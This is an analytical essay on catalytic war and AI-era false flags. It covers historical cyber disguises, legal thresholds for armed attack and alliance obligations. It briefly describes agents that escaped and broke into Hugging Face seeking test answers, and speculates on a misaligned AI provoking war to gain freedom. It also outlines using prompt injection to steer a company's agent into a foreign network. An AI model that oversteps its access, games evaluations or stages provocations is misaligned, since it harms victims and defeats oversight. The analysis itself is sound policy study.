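A third state or an armed group that wants two of its enemies to fight might frame one of them for an attack on the other. Strategists call a war started like this a catalytic war. Nobody has started a nuclear war this way. Hackers have carried out several false-flag operations, disguised so that someone else gets the blame, but the best-known ones didn't lead to fighting between states. AI accidents could make this kind of provocation easier, because the provocateur wouldn't have to cause the damage.

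### An idea from the early 1960s

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, discussed catalytic war in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he listed it alongside wars that begin by accident, miscalculation or calculation. Wohlstetter's compendium *Herman Kahn* (2010) gives the First World War as the example. The assassins of 1914 did not pretend to work for another power, so a third party can provoke a catalytic war without disguising who it is.

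Kahn was more worried about anonymous attacks. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, an extract from his 1962 book, he imagined a country that loses two cities to submarine-launched missiles and can't tell which of several navies fired them. He noted that a third power may run less risk by attacking if another country is the obvious suspect. In the payment case, the naval standoff makes the rival the obvious suspect.

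The physicist Donald Kobe formalized the idea of a catalytic war, one that a third party provokes between two rivals, in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), Kobe drew up tables of values for suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the usefulness of a catalytic war to each country. An analyst can use such tables to work out whom a country would suspect after an attack, whom it would hit, and who would be left better off. The provocateur hopes to be the least damaged country at the end.

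American strategists mostly feared that China might provoke a war between the superpowers. Hayes writes that this fear soon faded in the 1960s, because either superpower could have devastated China in return. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, calls it "clearly absurd", since a nuclear war between the superpowers would have been a disaster for China even if it had stayed out.

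The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" differently, to describe a nuclear strategy in which a state with a small arsenal hints that it may use its weapons so that a stronger patron, usually the United States, steps in to help. Narang argues that Israel, Pakistan and South Africa each followed this strategy at some point. Such a state wants its patron to know who is making the threat, whereas a provocateur in Kahn's sense usually wants to stay hidden.

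### What a provocateur needs

A disguised provocation leads to war only if the provocateur has a motive, the imitation is believable, the victim responds before checking who was responsible, and the accused rival retaliates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imitation convinces the victim half the time, that a convinced victim retaliates before checking one time in five, and that the rival retaliates in turn half the time. The provocateur then has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. If it also has a 50 per cent chance of being found out, trying makes sense only if the benefit it expects from a war is more than ten times the harm it would suffer from exposure. A small state that exposure could destroy would need an extraordinary reason to try, but exposure would do less harm to a group that expects to be hunted anyway.

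Whether a third party could provoke a war depends most on how hastily the victim reacts, which depends partly on how it has arranged its forces. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He found it hard to imagine an accident or mischief leading to full-scale war unless leaders thought they had to strike first. If a country's weapons can survive a surprise attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence, and its rival, knowing this, can be calmer too.

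A commander who finds an intruder in a missile-warning network may feel far more pressure to act than a finance ministry that finds one in a pension system. A third party trying to start a nuclear war would therefore have to attack a much better defended target.

### Three disguises and how long they lasted

In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist propaganda on its social media accounts. About two months later, French investigators were investigating a Russian group instead. Britain publicly blamed Russian military intelligence in 2018, and France did so in 2025. The jihadist disguise was unlikely to start a new conflict, because France was already bombing Islamic State in Iraq.

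The makers of Olympic Destroyer chose a more dangerous scapegoat, North Korea. The program disrupted the Wi-Fi and website of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, while a North Korean delegation that included Kim Jong Un's sister was in the stadium. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. About two weeks later, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence and believed it had tried to frame North Korea.

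In March, the security company Kaspersky explained part of the disguise. Windows programs can contain a hidden record of the tools used to build them, and the record in Olympic Destroyer matched one from a North Korean program. But the record did not fit the rest of the code, so someone had copied it. The Olympic organisers had confirmed an attack but declined to say who was behind it, so they had no accusation to withdraw.

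In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, had taken over and used tools and infrastructure belonging to Iranian hackers, who almost certainly did not know. The security company Symantec had described part of this in June and traced it back to January 2018, so it went on for well over a year before the public heard of it. Turla may have cared less about framing Iran than about getting into networks that the Iranians had already broken into.

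All three disguises eventually failed, and no government is known to have retaliated against the wrong state because of them. But they took between two weeks and about a year and a half to be publicly exposed, and in the payment case a disguise would need to last only five days. Intelligence services may have seen through the three disguises before the public did. The failure rate of such disguises is also unclear, because nobody can count the ones that still work.

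### Does AI make catalytic war likelier?

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived Kahn's idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), though he acknowledged that many people had thought it unworkable. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* summarizes the argument, which rests on four main premises: provocation is getting easier, attribution is hard, leaders judge badly under pressure, and nuclear systems are entangled with conventional ones.

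Kahn's provocateur needed a nuclear weapon, but Johnson's could use false satellite images, a fake video or an attack on warning systems. The claim that AI makes all of these easier is convincing for fake videos and intrusions into ordinary networks, but weaker for nuclear systems. Johnson conceded that an attack on nuclear systems was probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expected AI to lower the barrier. The automated attack that Google described in November 2026 targeted computers that were missing a security fix, which are much easier to attack than nuclear systems.

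Johnson argues that because attribution is hard, a provocateur could attack both rivals and convince each that the other was responsible. AI should make this easier by copying each group's coding style. But a "double-sided" attack has to fool two sets of investigators. It also leaves a clue that a one-sided attack does not, because a third party becomes a more likely explanation if both rivals complain of similar intrusions and each denies the other's charge. The rivals would notice this only if they were talking to each other.

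Some evidence supports the premise about judgement. In 2016 a website falsely reported an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The minister had believed a crude fabrication without checking it, although his only response was to post a message.

Johnson's other example, from another article for the Modern War Institute, is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. He writes that disinformation after a terrorist attack in Kashmir inflamed Indian politics and led to military retaliation against Pakistan. This overstates the role of disinformation. India already had a strong reason to retaliate, because a suicide bomber had killed about 40 Indian police and a militant group based in Pakistan had claimed responsibility. The crisis does show that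 a non-state group can provoke air strikes between two nuclear powers, in this case with a bombing and a public claim of responsibility. The two governments stopped after a few days.

Entanglement is the most worrying premise, because it gives the victim a reason to respond quickly. States often run nuclear and conventional operations through the same satellites and networks, so an intrusion aimed at one can look like preparation for a strike on the other. Acton shares this concern but disagrees about who the third party would be. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks. If the United States found one country's malicious software during a confrontation with another, it might blame the country it was already confronting, even though nobody had intended to start a conflict.

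An AI accident fits Acton's version well, and it removes the need for a provocateur's motive, the condition that made Kahn's version so implausible. The other three conditions still apply, and Acton is unsure how strongly a victim would retaliate. Officials who know their attribution is uncertain may hold back, but they may also fear that the intrusion is the start of an all-out attack.

The largest gap in Johnson's argument is how the provocation leads to war. He offers fictional scenarios, including one in which a state hires hackers to leak a fake video of a rival's commanders planning a first strike. In each, the deceived state attacks, and Johnson says little about why its leaders don't first ask for a second source. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons get used in scenarios when nobody has used them in practice since 1945. Johnson acknowledges that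 a back channel might calm things down in one of his scenarios.

Rivals rarely go to war over a single incident. AI probably makes it easier to stage a convincing provocation, but there is much less evidence that leaders would act on one before checking it.

### Using someone else's accident

A provocateur who exploits a real AI accident does not have to break into anything important. In the payment case, an intelligence officer from a third country could use the five days to plant false evidence. If one of the servers the AI agent rented was badly secured, the officer could leave a file there that points to the rival state. The officer could also publish a forged memo in which the rival's navy takes credit. Investigators would find real damage and a real intrusion, and only a small piece of the evidence would be forged.

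If planting a file carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure instead of 50, and the chance of starting a war is still 5 per cent, the provocateur has to value the war at only twice the harm it would suffer if exposed. That harm should also be smaller, since forging a memo is a lesser offence than stopping a country's pensions.

The provocateur needs to learn of the accident before the laboratory explains it, and can't know how long the explanation will take. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in in July 2026, a provocateur would have had five days before OpenAI's public admission. After the RubyGems attack in May, it would have been four months. A planted clue may also fail once the laboratory comes forward, because its records won't contain any trace of the rival. That could expose the forgery and give investigators a reason to look for the provocateur.

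A more ambitious provocateur could cause the accident itself. AI agents read web pages and files as they work, and someone can hide instructions in that material, a technique called prompt injection. If hidden instructions led an American company's agent to break into a Chinese ministry's network, every technical trace would correctly lead back to America. The nearest precedent is Turla's use of Iranian equipment. The disguise would be better than Olympic Destroyer's because the provocateur would not need to forge any evidence, but the company's logs would probably contain the hidden instructions.

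The accusing state can also stage the incident itself. Kahn warned of "arranged accidents", in which a large power stages or counterfeits a missile launch by a small nuclear state and uses it to justify disarming that state. He thought many people would applaud if the staging were good enough. A government looking for an excuse could do the same with a runaway AI agent, and it would not want to hear from the laboratory.

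### The accident as an alibi

A guilty state can use the same confusion to escape blame. It can design the attack to look like a fault, or wait until somebody traces the attack and then say that an AI agent got loose. Acton points out that a well-made cyber weapon can make a loss of data look like a malfunction, which lets the attacker strike again by surprise.

Kahn described the usual alternatives to claiming an accident in 1960, when writing about states that cheat on arms treaties. Wohlstetter quotes him as expecting a cheat to exploit any ambiguity in the evidence and accuse its accuser of inventing the rest, much as China has called the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign a fabrication. Claiming an accident has an advantage over flat denial because it disputes only the intent, so it is consistent with technical evidence that leads to the guilty state's own territory. The story works best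 if the agent supposedly belonged to a private company, because the state would have to answer for an agent of its own.

Every real accident makes it more believable when a government falsely calls its own operation an accident. Suppose that ten intrusions by AI agents are traceable to one country in a year. Nine are state operations and one is an accident, but the government calls all ten accidents. Its claim is true one time in ten. If the number of accidents rises to nine while the state operations stay the same, the claim is true half the time, and a victim who retaliates will be responding to an accident half the time.

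A victim can test the claim that a runaway AI agent caused the incident by asking for the agent's records before revealing its own. Anyone faking those records has to guess what the victim's computers recorded, and a wrong guess can expose the fake. The test is less useful when the accused refuses, because an innocent government may also decline to give a rival the logs of its country's most advanced AI system, which makes a refusal only weak evidence of guilt.

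### Could an AI be the provocateur?

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, might itself want two states to fight. Governments at war might pay less attention to supervising AI, and might give it more weapons and fewer restrictions in order to win, which could benefit a system that wanted more freedom. Such a system could forge messages or stage intrusions without recruiting anyone.

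An AI system deliberately provoking a war is a much more speculative possibility than the others a government has to consider after an AI accident. The system would need a lasting goal that a war would serve, a plan that its developers failed to notice, and enough skill to deceive two governments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers and showed no sign of caring who got blamed.

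The motive is also doubtful for the reason Acton gives about China. An AI system runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and a major war could destroy all of these. A system would have to want a crisis serious enough to loosen its restrictions and be confident that it could keep it from growing into a major war. Human provocateurs would also find it hard to judge whether they could contain a crisis, though some might be reckless enough to try.

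## When would an AI-caused incident count as an armed attack?

A government that believes a rival has attacked it may want to respond with force and ask its allies to help. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Few AI accidents would count as armed attacks. The harm must be grave enough, a state must be responsible for it and, in the view of many lawyers, someone must have intended it. In a crisis, though, officials apply these tests to what they believe happened, and they may mistake an accident for an attack.

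### How grave the harm must be

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It argued that it was defending neighbouring El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly supplying rebels. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, rejected that argument in 1986. The judges distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. They used an operation's "scale and effects" to tell an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". They also held that arming rebels could be an unlawful use of force without being an armed attack. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force.

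The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by independent experts at the invitation of the CCDCOE, applies the same test to cyber operations. It isn't binding, but Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, find that governments increasingly rely on it. Schmitt edited the manual, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence, but the paper quotes dozens of official statements. Most governments compare the consequences of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack. When nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, several also consider how quickly and directly the harm followed, how deep the intrusion went, and whether the operation had a military character.

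Some kinds of harm are clearly severe enough to count as an armed attack. New Zealand gives the example of disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling system and causing serious damage and loss of life. If an AI agent did this, the incident would meet the severity test whatever task the agent had been given.

It is less clear that financial harm could make an incident an armed attack. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, though it excludes harm that is limited or reversible. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has unambiguously said economic damage could be enough. Norway says that sabotage of a state's banking system may be a use of force, which is a lower threshold than an armed attack. The Netherlands sees no international consensus on attacks that cause neither deaths nor physical damage. Yoram Dinstein, an authority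 on the law of war, doubted that purely financial losses could be enough, but thought the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

The United States sets a lower threshold than almost every other state because it treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. The US and a European government could therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether the victim may respond with force.

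Several small operations can also add up to an armed attack. The Tallinn experts required convincing evidence that the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. If officials wrongly blame a rival for an AI accident, they may add it to the rival's real but minor operations and conclude that together they amount to an armed attack.

### Whose act it was

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001 when conduct is attributable to a state. A private laboratory's accident normally isn't, because Article 8 requires the state to have instructed, directed or controlled the conduct. The ICJ had earlier applied a demanding version of this test in the Nicaragua case. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the judges did not hold it responsible for all their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations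 in question. A government that only regulates an AI laboratory or buys its products has far less control over it than the United States had over the contras.

A government contract makes attribution harder. Suppose a defence ministry pays a laboratory to measure how well an agent can hack, and the agent escapes and breaks into a foreign network. Under the commission's commentary, the test is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The ministry would argue that the break-in went beyond the mission because it had ordered a test on practice targets, while the victim would argue that the break-in was incidental because the mission was hacking. The ministry's argument is better, but it would be much weaker if the ministry had also told the laboratory to switch off the safeguards.

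A state can also become responsible for a private act after the fact by adopting it as its own. The ICJ held in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders approved the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran and kept the hostages. A government might take on responsibility in the same way if it discovered that a laboratory's AI agent had strayed into a rival's network and arranged to keep it there to collect intelligence.

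An agent that a navy or intelligence service deploys is a much easier case. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, applies this rule to AI. The state must also have caused the harm, which Marques would test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct and whether it was reasonably foreseeable. A state that deploys an agent without adequate testing or supervision should expect some harm. Marques adds that tampering by outsiders would not usually excuse the state, because techniques such as data poisoning are well known. If a third party used hidden instructions to send a navy's agent into a hospital network, the navy's state might still be responsible.

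Such a government might plead force majeure, which excuses a state for failing to meet its obligations when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control prevented it from doing so. A state can't use this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that the excuse does not cover unintended harm by autonomous weapons. The accidents of 2026 strengthen that argument because no government can now plausibly call a runaway agent unforeseeable.

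A state that fails to prevent a private accident commits a lesser wrong than an armed attack. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, but it did not find that Albania had laid them. It later ordered Albania to pay compensation. Lawyers call this kind of obligation due diligence. By analogy, a government that knows an AI agent is loose in another country's networks should try to stop it.

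Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, a group of UN experts listed it among voluntary norms, and New Zealand has said it is not yet convinced that a specific cyber obligation exists. Even where the obligation applies, a government that neither knows nor should know about the AI agent has not breached it. A breach would entitle the victim to compensation and perhaps to countermeasures, but not to the use of force.

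Some states argue that they may defend themselves against an armed attack by a private group even if no state was behind it. Schmitt and Pakkam report that governments are split, while most of the Tallinn experts accepted the idea. Such a right would be of little use against an AI laboratory, which would presumably switch off its agent if told what the agent was doing.

### Can an accident be an armed attack?

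According to *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), an armed attack must be "deliberate, as opposed to accidental or negligent". A missile that launches because of a technical fault and lands in another country is not an armed attack, even if it injures people. The state that launched it may still owe compensation.

Graham relies partly on the ICJ's 2003 judgment in the Oil Platforms case, in which the judges asked whether a missile and mines had been aimed at the United States. The case is weak support, because somebody had fired the missile and laid the mines on purpose, and the judges were asking who the intended target was. The Nicaragua judgment is stronger support. The judges in that case found it hard to say whether some raids across Nicaragua's borders were armed attacks, partly because they knew so little about the "possible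 motivations". This suggests that they considered motivations relevant, as well as damage.

Marques, by contrast, reads the Nicaragua judgment as making effects decisive and intentions irrelevant. He argues more convincingly on practical grounds that a rule based on intent could leave victims without a remedy, because it may be impossible to reconstruct why an AI system did what it did.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider ban on force, but concedes that most writers disagree. He distinguishes three versions of the intent requirement. Suppose a navy sends an AI agent to wreck a port in state B.

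| What the agent does | State must intend to hit that target | State must intend force against that state | State must intend some use of force | Buchan: no intent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecks a hospital in B instead | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Wrecks a hospital in state C instead | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Was sent only to spy on B, but wrecks a hospital there | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

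Buchan still requires the state to have caused the harm, and he treats foreseeability as part of causation. The case in the last row is the closest to an AI accident, and the navy's government would not have used unlawful force there under any of the three versions of the intent requirement.

Both sides of the debate over an intent requirement cite the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed several Chinese nationals, and the United States blamed an outdated map. Supporters of the requirement note that China never specifically accused the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not". Diplomats made these statements in an emergency Security Council session, so reading a precise legal theory into them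 is risky. China did not claim a right to use force in return.

A government could accept Buchan's argument and still agree with Graham. An accident could breach the ban on force, so that the state responsible owes compensation, without being an armed attack that permits force in return. This seems the best answer for military AI, because it gives states a reason to test their systems without giving victims of a malfunction permission to use force. This answer depends on the gap that the Nicaragua judges left between force and armed attack. The United States doesn't recognise that gap, so it would need some other way to keep an accident from triggering self-defence. It does list intent among the factors to consider, but it also lets officials infer hostile intent from the circumstances, which they could easily do after an accident during a naval standoff.

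### Striking the wrong state in good faith

A government may honestly believe that a rival attacked it, use force in response and then learn that the rival was innocent. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and they disagree about whether it excuses the government.

The ICJ has come closest to answering this question in the Oil Platforms case. A missile hit a US-flagged tanker off Kuwait on 16 October 1987, and a mine damaged an American warship the following April. American warships retaliated both times, on 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988, by attacking offshore oil complexes. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) notes that Iran's national oil company ran the complexes for commercial purposes. Iran denied responsibility for the missile and the mine.

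The judges required the United States to prove its case. They found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. They also described the requirement that force be necessary as "strict and objective". But Iran won no compensation, because the judges found that the American attacks had not disrupted trade protected by the treaty it had sued under.

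In the Oil Platforms case, the United States lost on self-defence because its evidence was too weak. The judges did not say how the law would treat a state whose excellent evidence later turned out to be wrong, as might happen after a good false-flag operation or an AI accident on a rival's servers. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a critique of the judgment, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence.

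The Tallinn Manual applies a more lenient test, which is whether a state reasonably concluded from the information available at the time that an armed attack had occurred. Some governments took a similar view after the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in July 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for an honest mistake, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among those that seemed to agree. Iran argued, in a passage that Buchan quotes, that a mistake would not have made the act "any less unlawful". Iran and the United States settled in 1996, before the ICJ could rule.

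The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively defended a narrow excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes made when there is no time to deliberate. That might cover a captain with a few minutes to identify an aircraft, but it would not cover a cabinet that spent three days deciding whom to blame and got it wrong. After the events of 2026, a government would also struggle to defend its mistake as reasonable if it had never considered whether an AI agent could be responsible.

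Treating a mistaken strike as lawful self-defence because the mistake was reasonable would produce an absurd result. Graham points out that no state may use self-defence against lawful self-defence. An innocent rival would therefore have no right to defend itself. It makes more sense to treat the strike as unlawful and let the mistake reduce or remove the striker's responsibility afterwards. But the rival could then lawfully strike back if the first strike was grave enough, so excusing the mistake would do nothing to stop the escalation.

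The rules on countermeasures are stricter. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment "does so at its own risk", and may itself be responsible if the assessment is wrong. If the Tallinn Manual is right about self-defence, a government that wrongly disables a rival's server as a countermeasure could have less legal protection than one that wrongly fires a missile in self-defence. The urgency of an armed attack could justify this difference, but the difference also gives a government that isn't sure who attacked it an incentive to call the incident an armed attack.

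### What allies have promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so an ally may decide that sending investigators is enough. Members make joint decisions by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, so a single ally can block one. Collective self-defence also requires the victim to say that it has been attacked and to ask for help.

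The council has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 12 September it agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. It confirmed that they had been on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. The same approach could work after a suspected cyberattack. Allies could promise their support on the first day and wait to assign blame until investigators had identified who did it.

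NATO extended collective defence to cyberattacks at its Wales summit in 2014. Jamie Shea, a NATO official, said then that the alliance does not specify what would trigger a response, according to ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list*. This vagueness makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below the threshold, but it also means that allies must agree on the threshold during the crisis. In 2021 NATO added that a series of serious cyber operations could together count as an armed attack "in certain circumstances", as The Stack reported. At its 2023 summit, NATO repeated this and said that a single operation could also be enough.

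NATO does not appear to have published a separate threshold for AI. Its more recent statements are mostly about particular states. NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (May 2025) recognised that the Czech government had blamed China for a campaign against its own foreign ministry. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (July 2025) recognised that Estonia, France, Britain and the United States had blamed Russian military intelligence for other operations. Both times individual governments made the attribution and the alliance endorsed it, so one government's mistake could become the position of all 32 members. A further condemnation in 2026, reproduced in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, called Russia's cyber activities a threat to allied security. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*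 (2026) mentions "hybrid threats", a broad term for hostile acts short of open war.

Article 4 is easier to use. Any ally that believes its territory, independence or security is under threat can ask for consultations, without proving who is responsible. Poland did so in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake and Poland's government insisted it wasn't, but the allies didn't have to settle that before consulting.

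Poland had shown more caution in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early news reports blamed Russia. Within a day Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and Poland dropped the idea of invoking Article 4. Military surveillance of the area helped to settle the matter quickly, but there is no similar surveillance of a finance ministry's networks.

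The 2022 cyberattack on Albania was more like the payment case. It shut down many of the government's online services on 15 July. Albania blamed Iran on 7 September and broke off diplomatic relations, but Iran denied involvement. Albania's allies condemned the attack and expressed solidarity. Its government considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. It would have been hard to argue that this was an armed attack, because nobody is known to have died and the government got its main services running again. Albania also had little to gain from invoking Article 5, because it was already getting technical help from the United States. If a single ally had refused, the alliance would have looked divided.

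Other defence treaties have different triggers and promises. Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union applies to "armed aggression" on a member's territory, and obliges the others to help "by all the means in their power". Its wording is stronger than NATO's, but each government still decides what help to give, and the clause protects the policies of neutral members. France is the only country to have invoked it, after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. No state carried out those attacks, so members have already accepted that a private group can trigger the clause.

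The American treaties with Japan (1960) and with Australia and New Zealand (1951) commit each party to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. The Japanese treaty covers only attacks in territory that Japan administers. The United States and Japan said in 2019 that a cyberattack could trigger their treaty in certain circumstances, and that they would decide case by case after consulting each other. The United States and Australia agreed in 2011 to consult and choose a response if a cyberattack threatened either country's security. None of these commitments would automatically lead to war over an AI accident.

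### The payment case, step by step

The table compares the true facts of the payment case with what officials believe on the third day, and adds a variant in which the agent belonged to the rival's navy and went beyond its orders.

| Question | True facts | What officials believe on day three | Rival navy's agent exceeds its orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm grave enough? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
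| Is it a state's act? | No | Yes, the rival's | Yes, the rival's |
| Did anyone intend the harm? | No | Yes | No |
| Is force necessary? | No | Only if another attack is imminent | No, if the rival stops the agent |
| Strongest likely response | Claim against the laboratory | Countermeasures, at the victim's own risk | Countermeasures and a claim for compensation |

Five days without pensions is serious, but the government can pay the arrears once the system works again. The case for an armed attack would be stronger if people died because they couldn't buy medicine, or if the stoppage spread to the banks and lasted for months. Suppose the ministry's lawyers see a 30 per cent chance that the harm is grave enough, and its analysts, as in the earlier calculation, are 76 per cent sure the rival did it. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the rival has committed an armed attack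 is about 23 per cent.

Force would also have to be necessary to end the attack or prevent another, and Graham writes that retaliation is not self-defence. Bombing the rival's naval base, for example, would not restart the payment system. This requirement is a serious obstacle even for officials who are certain that the rival is guilty.

The more dangerous argument is that the intrusion, even if it is not an armed attack itself, is a warning of one. Most states accept that they may use force against an imminent armed attack. Australia and most of the Tallinn experts would allow it when the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. With the rival's ships nearby, officials might see the stopped payments as an attempt to cause chaos before an assault.

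If the government asked for help under Article 5, it would be asking the United States to help defend it against an accident that began in an American laboratory. Requesting consultations under Article 4 would be more useful, because the government could do so on the first day without naming a culprit, and the American officials taking part could ask their country's laboratories to check their logs.

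## What do governments do to a state they have blamed?

Governments usually answer a hostile cyber operation with protests, sanctions and expulsions, and very rarely with force. Ranked roughly by severity, their options are:

| Response | Evidence needed, and who sees it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | None; the accused sees what the accuser chooses to share | Another private message |
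| Public accusation | None; everyone sees what the accuser publishes | A retraction |
| Indictment (US) | Probable cause, shown to a grand jury in private; full proof only at a trial | Prosecutors ask a judge to dismiss it |
| Sanctions | Written reasons, sometimes with secret evidence; a court may review them | The government removes the name, but lost business may not return |
| Expelling diplomats | None | The government accepts replacements |
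| Breaking relations | None | Both governments agree to restore them |
| Covert cyber reply | Secret intelligence, shown to a few officials | The attacker can stop, but may not be able to repair the damage |
| Force | Proof of an armed attack, if anyone challenges it | Nobody can undo deaths |

A government sometimes has to produce less evidence for a more severe response. American prosecutors must persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens, before they can indict a single foreign officer. But the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a government expel any number of diplomats without giving a reason.

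Officials sometimes choose a milder response because their evidence is weak. In April 2021 American intelligence agencies had only "low to moderate confidence" that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops, partly by offering money. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), the government warned Moscow through diplomatic, intelligence and military channels, and did not base any of the penalties it announced that day on the claim. A private warning was sensible given the weak evidence, but this one did not stay private, because the officials also described the finding to reporters.

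### Sanctions over the Sony hack

In November 2014 hackers stole and destroyed data at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. Two weeks later President Barack Obama authorised sanctions that initially covered ten people and three organisations (Miller, 2015, *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack*). The sanctions did North Korea little further harm because, according to SanctionLaw's *Treasury Rings in the New Year with DPRK Sanctions*, the three organisations were already under American sanctions and most of the ten people had links to a North Korean arms trader.

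Many security experts doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony. Some suspected a disgruntled employee because the hackers seemed to know Sony's systems well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014). A language analysis described in *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014) suggested that the hackers were most likely Russian. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor quoted in TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack*, pointed out that if the United States could recognise North Korea's methods, another country could copy them.

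Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, noted that Sony and the government both had something to gain from blaming North Korea. Sony might find it easier to defend itself against lawsuits, and the government could warn other hackers that it would catch them. The security researcher Marc Rogers called the evidence circumstantial. In Nextgov's *The FBI, North Korea and the future of cyber investigations* (2015), he argued that the FBI should say so if it had relied on secret intercepts.

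The published evidence was thin, as the critics said, but North Korea probably was the culprit. In January 2015 the FBI's director said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Korea used. In September 2018 American prosecutors published a long complaint against a North Korean programmer, linking accounts and code from the Sony hack to other attacks. Outsiders had no detailed case to examine for nearly four years, so a mistaken accusation would have been just as hard to expose during that time.

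More recent American sanctions have given more detail about individuals. In August 2026 the Treasury sanctioned five Iranians, a week after prosecutors indicted them for breaking into American energy companies, hospitals and government offices. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) reports that the five were among nearly 60 targets sanctioned together, most of them unconnected with hacking. The Treasury said that the group often worked for Iran's intelligence ministry, but that some members put their own profits first and even attacked Iranian companies. An investigator who correctly identified these hackers would still need to find out whom they were working for at the time of an attack.

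### Expulsions and Russia's replies

On 29 December 2016 the United States punished Russia for using hacking to interfere in that year's presidential election. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), the government sanctioned nine people and organisations, gave 35 Russian officials 72 hours to leave, and closed two Russian compounds. The formal reason for the expulsions and closures was Russia's harassment of American diplomats, not the hacking, so the government could have kept those penalties without contradicting itself if the hacking accusation had proved false.

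Russia's foreign minister proposed expelling 35 Americans in return. President Vladimir Putin refused the next day but reserved the right to retaliate later, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Rejects Retaliatory Sanctions in Cheeky 'New Year' Statement* (2016). Donald Trump was three weeks from taking office, and Putin presumably hoped for better relations.

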